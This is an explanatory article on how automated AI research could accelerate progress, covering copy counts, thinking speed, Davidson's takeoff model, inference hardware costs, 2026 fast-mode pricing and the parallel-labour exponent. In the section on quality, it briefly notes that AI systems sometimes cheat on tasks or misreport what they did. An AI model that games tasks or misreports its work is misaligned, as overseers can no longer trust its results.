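# How faster thinking and concentrated AI labour could speed up AI research

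## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Once AI systems can do it themselves, the argument goes, the research workforce could become much faster and larger within months. A company can start another copy of an AI model (one running instance, counted as one worker) about as quickly as a chip can load it, whereas no company can hire and train a million human researchers in a year at any salary. It can also move chips from serving customers to doing research on the same day.

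In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper by academics and staff of AI companies, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading developer's chips could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. They also estimate that if AI research were fully automated, efficiency gains at today's rate would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Both rough estimates assume that AI copies can do the whole job at an expert's level and cost about as much to run as present systems.

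### What AI researchers produce

A researcher at an AI company proposes an idea, writes the code to try it, runs an experiment and interprets the result. Suppose she suspects that a model would learn more from its training examples in a different order. She trains one small model with the new order and one without, and compares their scores. If the difference looks real, she repeats the test at a larger size, since some tricks that help small models do little for large ones, and vice versa. Ideas that pass both tests go into the company's next big training run. She spends part of this process thinking and typing, and part of it waiting for chips to finish running the experiments.

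The end result is software progress (or algorithmic progress), which is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and training methods, with the amount of compute held fixed. Compute is computing power, which researchers measure in chips or in arithmetic operations. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, or a little more than sixfold over a year. At that rate, a model that needed 1,000 chips for a month of training could be matched a year later with about 160 of the same chips running for a month.

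A company can use such a gain to save chips or to train something better with the chips it has. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) gave the example of one arithmetic operation in a 2025 training run doing as much as ten with 2020 algorithms. The measure is convenient but somewhat inaccurate, because it treats every new idea as equivalent to extra chips, while some ideas let a system do things that no affordable number of chips would have achieved before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to weigh cheaper systems against more capable ones in a single number.

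Better chips count as progress too, but a new chip design usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once. Most of the recent argument is therefore about software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research group Forethought, makes the strongest version of the argument, that software progress alone could plausibly bring faster and faster advances even if the stock of hardware never grew after full automation.

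Some kinds of software progress also take less compute to develop than others. In a talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson pointed to improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better ways of getting a model to use what it has learned. He argued that many of these depend mainly on clever people thinking of new tricks and do not need large experiments. If he is right, extra thinking would speed up this part of AI research first.

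### Number, speed and quality

Chan and colleagues describe the automated workforce as larger, faster and smarter than the human one. As a first piece of bookkeeping:

research labour ≈ number of copies × thinking speed × quality of each copy's work

Thinking speed means how much cognitive work one copy does per hour, relative to a human doing the same work. A thousand copies that think ten times as fast as a person, but no better, supply as many researcher-hours as ten thousand people. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of his 2023 study, measures AI output by the number of remote human workers who would have added the same value. This measure combines the number of copies, their speed and the quality of their thinking. If people and AI systems together make as much software progress in a month as 1,000 such workers would have made unaided, their joint output is 1,000 worker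 equivalents. Davidson counts their output jointly because, until AI can do everything, each side's work depends on the other's.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The comparison suggests why the formula above is only approximate. Sixty ovens that each take an hour cannot produce one good cake in ten minutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and one of the earliest to work on these questions, argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. He added that a chimpanzee, whose brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, cannot do in four years what a human does in one. Speed, number and quality each have their own limits, so a tenfold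 gain in one need not equal a tenfold gain in another.

The argument about automated AI research depends mainly on how many copies of an AI can run and how fast they work. Software has these advantages over people even when it is no cleverer. Number and speed are also easier to reason about than cleverness, because one can count copies and time them, while nobody has a good scale for how much better one research idea is than another.

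Quality still matters, though, partly because even a million copies of an AI system are no substitute for a researcher if none of them can finish a research project. Present systems still fall short in places. Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on a task or misreport what they did, so somebody has to check their work, which reduces the gain from speed.

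The quality of AI researchers can change along with their speed and number. Software progress can let the same chips run more copies of a model by reducing the compute each copy needs, and it can also make training more efficient, which produces a more capable model. Chan and colleagues have to assume, with some unease, that capability converts into an equivalent number of researchers at a constant rate. They suspect that this assumption undervalues quality, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. An estimate based only on speed and headcount could therefore be too low for systems better than the best people, and far too high for systems slightly worse than a competent professional.

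### Where the idea came from

In 1965, before any system existed that could test the idea, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so would design a better successor. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, set out a version about speed in 1985. In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, that stated this version in a few lines, and Laurel Papworth (2005) reproduced its opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work, and that AI systems do this work while running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 +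 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so on these assumptions speed becomes infinite four years after machines match people.

Yudkowsky returned to the sum in 2008 with more care. Let *y* be the amount of research time that the researchers have lived through, and let chip speed grow exponentially with it, so that speed equals e^*y* in suitable units. Researchers who run on those chips live through time at the rate of the chips' speed. That gives

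d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, with the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

which goes to infinity at the finite date *C*. He did not believe this would happen. Physics does not permit infinite computation in finite time, and if chip design hit a problem that took ten years of research to solve, the digital researchers would have to work through the same ten years, only compressed on the outside calendar. They would also need fast instruments and robots to match their fast minds. If those lagged, the lag would set the pace.

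The useful part of the 2008 essay is its distinction between a better tool, which speeds up the part of the job that uses it, and a faster researcher, who speeds up everything that waits on the researcher. Yudkowsky guessed that giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel computers from ten years in the future would hardly matter, and that the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen. When a commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design on old machines, Yudkowsky conceded that he had no inside knowledge of Intel. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, a jump of six doublings would make them think 64 times as fast by the outside clock, and chip technology would advance faster by the same factor.

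In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of mind a speed superintelligence. It can do what a human mind can do, only much faster, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. He also described collective superintelligence, which is made of many smaller minds working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. The three types correspond closely to speed, number and quality in the formula above. They describe what such systems could do, but not how quickly AI research would move if a company had them.

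### Davidson's growth model

Davidson's 2023 report turned that question into a calculation. It starts from the size of the largest training run, measured in effective compute. This is the product of software quality, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. More effective compute trains an AI that can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. Some of those tasks are part of software and hardware research, so AI adds to human labour there, research speeds up, the next training run is effectively larger, and the cycle repeats. The model also includes two factors that slow this cycle. Each further improvement takes more research than the last, and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the gains from those it can. Even after full automation, the compute available for experiments limits software research. Davidson used the model to estimate the length of takeoff, broadly the period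 in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it and more. He measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%. "Readily" means at a profit and within a year of adjustment. There must also be enough chips to run AI copies in place of all the people who do those tasks.

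Other authors measure takeoff from different starting points. Bostrom's takeoff begins with human-level AI, roughly where Davidson's ends, and runs to superintelligence. Some later writers count from the automation of AI research. Two forecasts of "a one-year takeoff" may therefore describe quite different periods of AI development.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, his 100% point required 10,000 times as much effective compute as his 20% point. In his model, closing that gap took about twelve years with human investment alone, and about five when the AI systems' own labour was included. His median fell to about three years once he also allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. He guessed that going from human-level AI to something far superior would take less than a year, chiefly because human-level AI would let developers multiply their software research effort more than tenfold.

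Davidson's median date for AI that could perform all cognitive tasks was 2043, and he judged that the systems of his day could automate less than 1% of them. He assumed that the software for training such an AI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, which he called conservative, but in 2026 Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 4.5 months for training efficiency. Davidson's numbers have dated more than the structure of his forecasts, which is still the usual starting point for arguments about how AI labour feeds back into AI progress.

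### The position in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says the company is handing a growing share of its development work to AI, but that a system able to design its own successor without people does not yet exist and is not inevitable.

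Whether such a system would speed up research as much as the claim supposes depends on several things that people can dispute separately:

- How fast can a copy think, compared with a person doing the same work?
- How useful is that speed, when a company could often spend the same chips on a larger number of slower copies?
- Which parts of research keep their old pace however fast the researchers think? A large training run, for instance, can take three months or more.
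- How many copies could work on AI research at once, and how many of them would duplicate one another's efforts?
- Who decides how many do, given that the same copies could be earning money from customers?
- Does the gain last? Every improvement adds to the labour available for finding the next one, and usually makes the next one harder to find.

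## What it means for an AI to think faster than a person

Forecasters usually give the speed of an AI researcher as a single number, such as 30 or 50 times human speed. A single number can obscure the difference between how fast a model produces text and how fast it finishes a task. A model may produce text seventy times faster than a person types and still take as long as an engineer to fix a bug, because it writes a lot before reaching the answer or spends most of its time waiting for tests to run.

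### Four measures of speed

AI companies mostly advertise output speed, the number of tokens a model generates per second. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* lists output speed separately from the time a model takes to complete a task and the wait before its first token appears.

Task time is the time between giving a model a task and having a usable result. It depends on the model's output speed, how many tokens it needs and how often it fails. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, 2025) accounts for failure by computing the expected cost of a correct answer, and the same correction works for time. A model that takes ten minutes per attempt and succeeds one time in five needs fifty minutes per success on average, plus the time someone needs to tell the successes from the failures.

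An AI can also work more hours than a person. Even if it thinks no faster, a copy that runs all 168 hours of the week does three times as much as a person who works eight hours every day, and 4.2 times as much as one who works a forty-hour week.

Copies also lose time waiting on tools. An AI agent (a model that works through a task by using software) runs programs, searches files and loads web pages, and these steps take just as long when the model writes faster. The longest waits are for experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

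Thinking speed is the amount of cognitive work an AI does per hour relative to a person doing the same work. The closest measure is task time, excluding time spent waiting. Published figures rarely include thinking speed, so one has to infer it from output speeds or task times, and both inferences require assumptions about people.

### From tokens per second to human speed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's output speed as 62.2 tokens per second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 47 words per second, or 2,800 per minute. How many times faster than a person this is depends on which human rate is used. People speak at about 150 words a minute and type at perhaps 40. Somebody drafting a technical report may finish 500 words in an hour, or about eight a minute.

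Current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users see little of it. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, only one token in eleven is part of the answer, and the rate of finished text falls from 2,800 words a minute to about 250.

| Human rate used for comparison | No hidden reasoning | 10 hidden tokens per visible token | 100 hidden tokens per visible token |
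|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking, 150 words a minute | 19× | 1.7× | 0.2× |
| Typing, 40 words a minute | 70× | 6× | 0.7× |
| Drafting a report, 500 words an hour | 340× | 31× | 3× |

The same measured output rate can therefore give any multiple from 0.2 to 340, depending on the comparison. Comparing the model's finished text with the speed of speech is unfair, because it counts the model's thinking time but not the time a person spends thinking before speaking. The drafting comparison is better because it includes thinking time for both. Another option is to compare all of the model's output, including its hidden reasoning, with the speed of speech, which gives 19. But that works only if a page of the model's reasoning makes as much progress as a page of a person's, and a model may need twenty pages to reach an answer that an expert sees at once.

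Artificial Analysis also found that Fable 5.1 wrote 110 million tokens while taking the firm's standard set of tests. One copy writing them in sequence at 62.2 tokens per second would need about twenty days. If a developer could teach the model to reason in half as many tokens, that time would halve, just as it would if the chips ran twice as fast.

### Why a model has no fixed speed

A company can run the same model at quite different speeds because of how language models generate text. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so a model cannot write the end of a sentence before it has written the beginning. For every token, the chips have to run the whole model again, which means fetching from memory its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Reading a prompt is much quicker because all its tokens already exist and the chips can process them at the same time.

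Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out what this means for speed and cost. In the simplest case, a model runs on one chip and answers short requests. The time per token is then the longer of two times:

time per token = max( *pN* / *B* , 2*Nb* / *C* )

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* is the number of bytes each weight takes, and *B* is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second. *C* is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, and *b* is the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. The left-hand term is the time needed to read the weights once, and the right-hand term is the time needed for the arithmetic, which takes about two operations per weight for each request.

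Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do about a thousand trillion operations per second. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's next token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip that served one user would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. But the chip can read the weights once and use them for many users. Up to a batch of about 300, the arithmetic finishes before the reading does, so each user still gets around 200 tokens per second. Above 300, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so each user gets tokens more slowly and the cost per token stops falling.

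In practice, speed and cost begin to conflict at much smaller batches. The chip stores data about each user's conversation so far and rereads it for every token, and users cannot share this data. Large models also run on several chips, which have to pass data to each other for every request in the batch. A company that wants a faster service can therefore put fewer users on each group of chips. Each token arrives sooner, but fewer users share the cost of reading the weights, so each has to pay more.

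Adding chips also helps, up to a point. If a company splits the weights over more chips, each chip has less to read. But a model consists of layers that run one after another, and the chips typically have to combine their results four times in each layer. If each hop between neighbouring chips takes a microsecond, Erdil's simplest formula for *G* chips and *L* layers is

time per token = 4*L* × 2 microseconds × (√*G* − 1) + *pN* / (*GB*)

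Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, would take 42 milliseconds per token on a single chip, if it fitted on one. With 26 chips, reading the weights takes 1.6 milliseconds and exchanging results between chips takes 2.6, which allows about 234 tokens per second. With 100 chips, reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges take 5.8, so the speed falls to about 160 tokens per second. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower, however large the budget.

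This formula understates the cost of speed because it leaves out any limit on how much data the network between the chips can carry. Without that limit, which Erdil says is unrealistic to ignore, the highest possible speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest service. In the fuller version of the model, the cost rises much further. To reproduce the speeds that companies offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. If that is right, increasing speed by 1% from those levels would have cost companies about 3% more per token.

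### How developers make models faster

The simplest way to make a model run faster is to make it smaller. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with a hundredth of the weights runs about ten times as fast. Google's best times for three sizes of its PaLM model fit this well: 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them, which makes them faster for their size. Storing each weight in half as many bytes usually cuts the time per token by only about 20%.

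Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a smaller, faster one draft several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass, which it can do because the tokens already exist, as in a prompt. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft. The acceptance and replacement rules give the text exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't drop.

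Suppose the small model drafts five tokens, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, and takes a tenth as long per token as the large model. By Erdil's formula, a round yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens, and takes 1.5 times as long as one ordinary step, so output is about 2.2 times as fast. In the fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33.

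Newer GPUs have mostly lowered the cost of running a model and have raised its top speed only modestly. Erdil estimates that the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100.

Some companies have designed chips for fast output. Cerebras makes a chip out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory right beside the arithmetic units. According to Cerebras (2026), the wafer can read 21 petabytes per second, over 6,000 times the H100's rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so its successive layers run on successive wafers, and only intermediate results travel between them. The model generates up to 750 tokens per second this way. In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model nearly 7 times* (2026) reported 981 tokens per second for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6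 on the same kind of hardware. That was 6.7 times as fast as the best service on ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) and 23 times the median.

Cerebras attributes the slowness of ordinary chips mainly to memory, whereas Erdil thinks communication delays between chips matter more. Erdil cites Groq, another maker of specialised chips, whose product had about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth but produced text only two to three times as fast as the quickest Nvidia-based service. The results from Cerebras do not show which explanation is right, because its design removes much of the communication as well as the memory problem. Cerebras and Erdil agree that past some point, adding ordinary chips makes a model slower.

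The remaining physical limit comes from steps that have to happen in order. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. Light travels 400 kilometres in that time, so the size of the machine room matters little, but small fixed delays add up. Erdil assumes that Nvidia's standard software needs 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange between chips. An 80-layer model with four exchanges per layer would then spend 2.2 milliseconds per token starting exchanges, which would limit it to about 460 tokens per second without speculative decoding, however fast its memory. Engineers can reduce the number of exchanges or the delay at each one, and some designs already need two per layer instead of four, but they cannot eliminate the sequence entirely.

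### What speed costs in 2026

Leading models on standard service now produce between 50 and 65 tokens per second. Fable 5.1's 62.2 is typical, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell fast modes at a higher price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes its version as the same model in a different configuration, with the same quality. Customers choose separately how much reasoning the model should do. For three models, both the speed ratio and the price ratio are public:

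| Fast mode | Speed relative to standard | Price per token relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× |

Willison's *7th February 2026* (2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* both give the February prices as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens at standard speed, and $30 and $150 in fast mode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for standard service and $16 and $80 for fast mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?* gives standard prices of $5 and $30, and double those in fast mode. OpenAI's own list gives $8 and $40 for fast mode, so one of the prices has probably changed since.

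These prices are per token, so a copy's hourly cost rises with its speed as well as its token price. A Fable 5.2 copy in fast mode does up to 2.5 times as much work per hour and each token costs twice as much, so it costs up to five times as much per hour. A customer with a fixed budget who switches every copy to fast mode gets half as much work done. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the customer gains from having one result sooner rather than several later.

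Half is still much better than the sixth that customers got in February. It is also far better than Erdil's estimate for 2024 would imply. If each 1% of extra speed still cost 3% more, a 2.5-fold speedup would multiply the price by almost 16. However, the price may not reflect the company's costs, since a company can sell a new service at a loss or with a large margin. The standard service may also be slower and cheaper than the services Erdil studied.

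The advertised speeds are also maximums. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is well below 2.5 times the standard rate. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The prices are $20 and $100, twice the standard prices in Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A few customers can get much higher speeds. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on Cerebras chips that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times standard speed. OpenAI opened it to a small group of customers, with plans to expand access as capacity grows, and had not published a price when Appwrite compared the options. In December, Cerebras and Nvidia announced combined systems in which Nvidia's chips process the prompts and Cerebras's generate the replies, so that each kind of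 chip does the part it is suited to.

### From faster tokens to faster work

Ultrafast mode is a useful test because it runs the same model as the standard service and differs only in hardware. Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks from GDPval, a set of professional assignments such as legal and engineering documents. The model finished them 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode, although it generated tokens up to 14 times faster.

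This allows a rough estimate of how much of the time goes on something other than generating text. If generation took a fraction *f* of the original time and became 14 times faster, the new time is (1 − *f*) + *f*/14 of the old one. Setting this equal to 1/5.6 gives *f* ≈ 0.88. The other 12% presumably went on running tools, processing prompts and moving data. Even infinitely fast output would make the work only about nine times faster. The 12% may be an overestimate, since 14 is the maximum gain in output speed and the average was probably lower.

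On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions where generating text takes most of the time, Cerebras reports a gain of 6.9 times. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that Ultrafast finished the exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, compared with 78 hours and 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This gain is smaller than the difference in output speed, where Ultrafast was 11 times as fast. Different models write different amounts, so this comparison isolates the effect of speed less well than the GDPval one. Cerebras makes the chips and ran all of these tests itself, so they may well favour tasks that suit its chips.

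Research at OpenAI seems to benefit in a similar way. Its staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to shorten this cycle enough to fit several rounds into a working day. People would then learn from their results much faster, though the speedup would be well below fourteenfold if each round takes hours.

### The speeds that forecasts assume

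In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that future AI systems could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He added that the physical world or slow software might slow them down.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) defines full automation of AI research as the point at which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The total amount of thinking then rises 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden stipulated the 30 because they needed a single definition to work with, and did not measure it. They also quote an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute might allow a thousand times as many copies that think four times as fast and are more capable. Speed would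 then rise from 30 to 120 times human speed, so little of the gain would go into speed. By Erdil's square-root rule, making a model four times faster requires making it about sixteen times smaller.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) describe a company with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. They took both numbers more or less from the forecast *AI 2027*, and Greenblatt got similar ones independently. The 50-fold speedup includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, which leaves about 17 for each hour worked. Part of that 17 comes from handing easy jobs to weaker, faster models. If Forethought's 30-fold speedup is per hour worked, it is equivalent to 90 on this scale, so Forethought may be assuming a larger speedup than Greenblatt and Lifland despite its lower number.

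Their scenario also gives each fast copy about ten H100 chips, or a fifth of a chip for every multiple of human speed, and explicitly leaves out the efficiency a company would gain by running its copies more slowly. At 2026 fast-mode prices, this omission makes a difference of about a factor of two for a modest increase in speed, and perhaps more for a large one.

Multiples like these look achievable with present hardware for work that needs a moderate amount of reasoning. For harder work, they depend on how many tokens the model uses per useful result, which chip makers do not control. The 2026 tests are not direct evidence for either case, because they compared one service with another and did not time people on the same tasks. In the drafting example, a model at standard speed that needs ten hidden tokens for each visible one already drafts about 31 times as fast as a person, close to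 Forethought's assumption. If it needs a hundred, it drafts about 3 times as fast. Moving it to Ultrafast and applying the measured 5.6-fold gain would raise that to about 19 times.

### Whether the first AI researchers would be slow

One objection is that the first AI system that can do a top researcher's job may be expensive and slow, because developers often get a new ability out of a model by letting it reason for a very long time before they manage to get the same result cheaply. Suppose a project that takes a person two weeks, or 80 working hours, needs ten million tokens of reasoning in sequence. At 62 tokens per second, that takes 45 hours, so the AI is less than twice as fast per hour worked. Even counting the nights and weekends when the person isn't working, the AI finishes only 7.5 times sooner. At 750 tokens per second, it would take under four hours.

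Long reasoning also makes each token slower, because the data that the chips must store and re-read for each user grows with the length of the text. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of this data per user for every new token after the first 100,000, plus 244 gigabytes of weights. With more than about seven users in a batch, reading this data takes longer than reading the weights, and sharing the chips among more users no longer saves much. Newer designs reduce the problem. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores about a sixth as much data per token of text.

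Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the first automated researchers may be fewer and slower than in their scenario. They expect both number and speed to rise quickly afterwards, and suggest reading the scenario as describing the situation after costs have had some time to fall. Erol's figures support them on cost, showing that over about a year up to April 2025, the lowest cost of getting a correct answer to a complex quantitative problem roughly halved every few months.

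However, a company can make answers cheaper without making them faster, for example by serving more users at once, which slows the answers each user gets. The reply works better for improvements that let a model reason in fewer tokens, or let a smaller model do the same job, since these reduce both cost and time. The fall in the price of fast modes during 2026 is also more direct evidence, because it concerns speed itself. And some long reasoning consists of many separate attempts at a problem, which a company can run at the same time on different chips. In that case, the first AI researchers would be expensive but not especially slow.

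The delay could still matter, because if costs halve every four months, a tenfold reduction takes a little over a year. Some forecasts allow less time than that for the whole period from automated research to superintelligence. The early, slow copies might shorten the delay by improving their own efficiency, but they would be working much closer to human speed than to 30 or 50 times human speed.

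## Why one fast researcher can be worth more than many slow ones

A company gets less total work from its chips by running a few fast copies of a model than by running many slow ones. But some research work has to be done in order, and adding copies doesn't speed it up.

The diagram below shows a small research project, with the number of days one person would need for each step. A step can start only after everything to its left is finished.

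```
                    ┌── training code (3) ──┐
plan the test (2) ──┼── scoring code (3) ───┼── join and debug (2) ── interpret results (2)
                    └── data set (3) ───────┘
```

The six steps would take one person 15 days. Three people can share the middle steps and finish in 9 days. A fourth person would have nothing to do, so thirty people would also take 9 days. One worker who thinks three times as fast finishes in 5 days, and one who thinks thirty times as fast finishes in half a day, because every step gets shorter, including those that can't be shared. These figures leave out the time the chips need to run the experiment, which is the same in every case.

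A manager could divide the middle steps further. Nine people might finish them in one day instead of three, but joining their nine pieces might take three days instead of two, so tripling the staff would save one day overall.

Extra people can also start other projects, which is how companies use most of their researchers. This works well if the projects are different and don't need each other's results. But if each of ten projects builds on the one before, the series takes 90 days whether three people work on it or three thousand.

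The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of an algorithm are no more useful than one. He also describes a factory trying to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

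### The parallel exponent

Growth economists and AI forecasters usually summarise all this in one number, the parallel exponent λ:

useful labour = thinking speed × (number of workers)^λ

If λ is 1, every extra worker adds as much as the last, and if it is 0, extra workers add nothing. Thinking speed has no exponent, because a worker who thinks twice as fast does the same steps in the same order in half the time. The table shows how much useful labour a company gains by multiplying its number of workers while their thinking speed stays the same.

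| Increase in workers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 30× | 3.9× | 7.7× | 11× |
| 1,000× | 16× | 63× | 126× |

λ is below 1 partly because researchers duplicate each other's ideas. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they will cover only about 63 of the ideas. They can avoid this by talking to each other, but that takes time, and the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Some workers also have to wait for others to finish, as in the diagram.

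No number of chips could remove all the waiting. When a model learns, each change to its weights depends on the changes before it. Trammell considers the extreme alternative of skipping the learning and trying every possible version of a 10-trillion-weight model at once. Even if each weight were a single bit, storing every version would take so much space that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

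### Where the values come from

The exponent comes from semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady progress requires growing research effort. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists studies since about 2019 that apply these models to automated research, including several by Davidson. Economists designed these models for whole economies and industries over decades. As Chan and colleagues point out, a well-known 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Such data cannot show what happens when a company adds only people.

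Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used 0.7 for λ. Davidson and Houlden's later paper for Forethought uses 0.6, and they write in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about its value. Some forecasters use 0.4 as a harsh case. They believe it comes from studies of software engineering, but do not say which ones. With λ at 0.4, 1,000 researchers are worth as much as 100 who think 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But the same 1,000 are also worth as much as a single researcher who thinks 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. A value that fits a modest change in headcount may be badly wrong for a large one.

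In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland let the exponent fall as the company grows. Their scenario implies a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the fivefold increase multiplies useful labour by 3.1 and the fiftyfold increase by 3.2. They chose the sizes to compare a company that loses workers with one that gains them, allowing fairly aggressively for a penalty that grows with headcount, and did not measure either exponent.

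Trammell objects to any fixed exponent above zero because it implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough workers. He thinks there is a limit, at any given time, to how many researchers a company can use productively. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Better tools raise the limit, but inventing them also takes research.

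Direct estimates for AI research are not much help. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI and got a λ of 1.40. Taken literally, that would mean doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if every new researcher made the others more productive. More likely, something else grew at the same time. Chan and colleagues warn that compute increased rapidly over those years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The estimates also measure labour by counting papers' authors, which can overstate or understate it depending on which papers are included.

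No company has ever had researchers who think ten times as fast as others, so past data can at best show the effect of having more researchers. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree greatly about how much a million excellent AI researchers would speed up progress, and that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

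### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

Davidson and Houlden use λ to estimate how much their 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would speed up software progress. They also need the labour exponent α, which allows for the fact that research takes experiment compute as well as labour:

rate of software progress ∝ (thinking speed × copies^λ)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

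They set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, and hold experiment compute constant. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the rate of software progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Making them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two changes multiply the rate by about 15.

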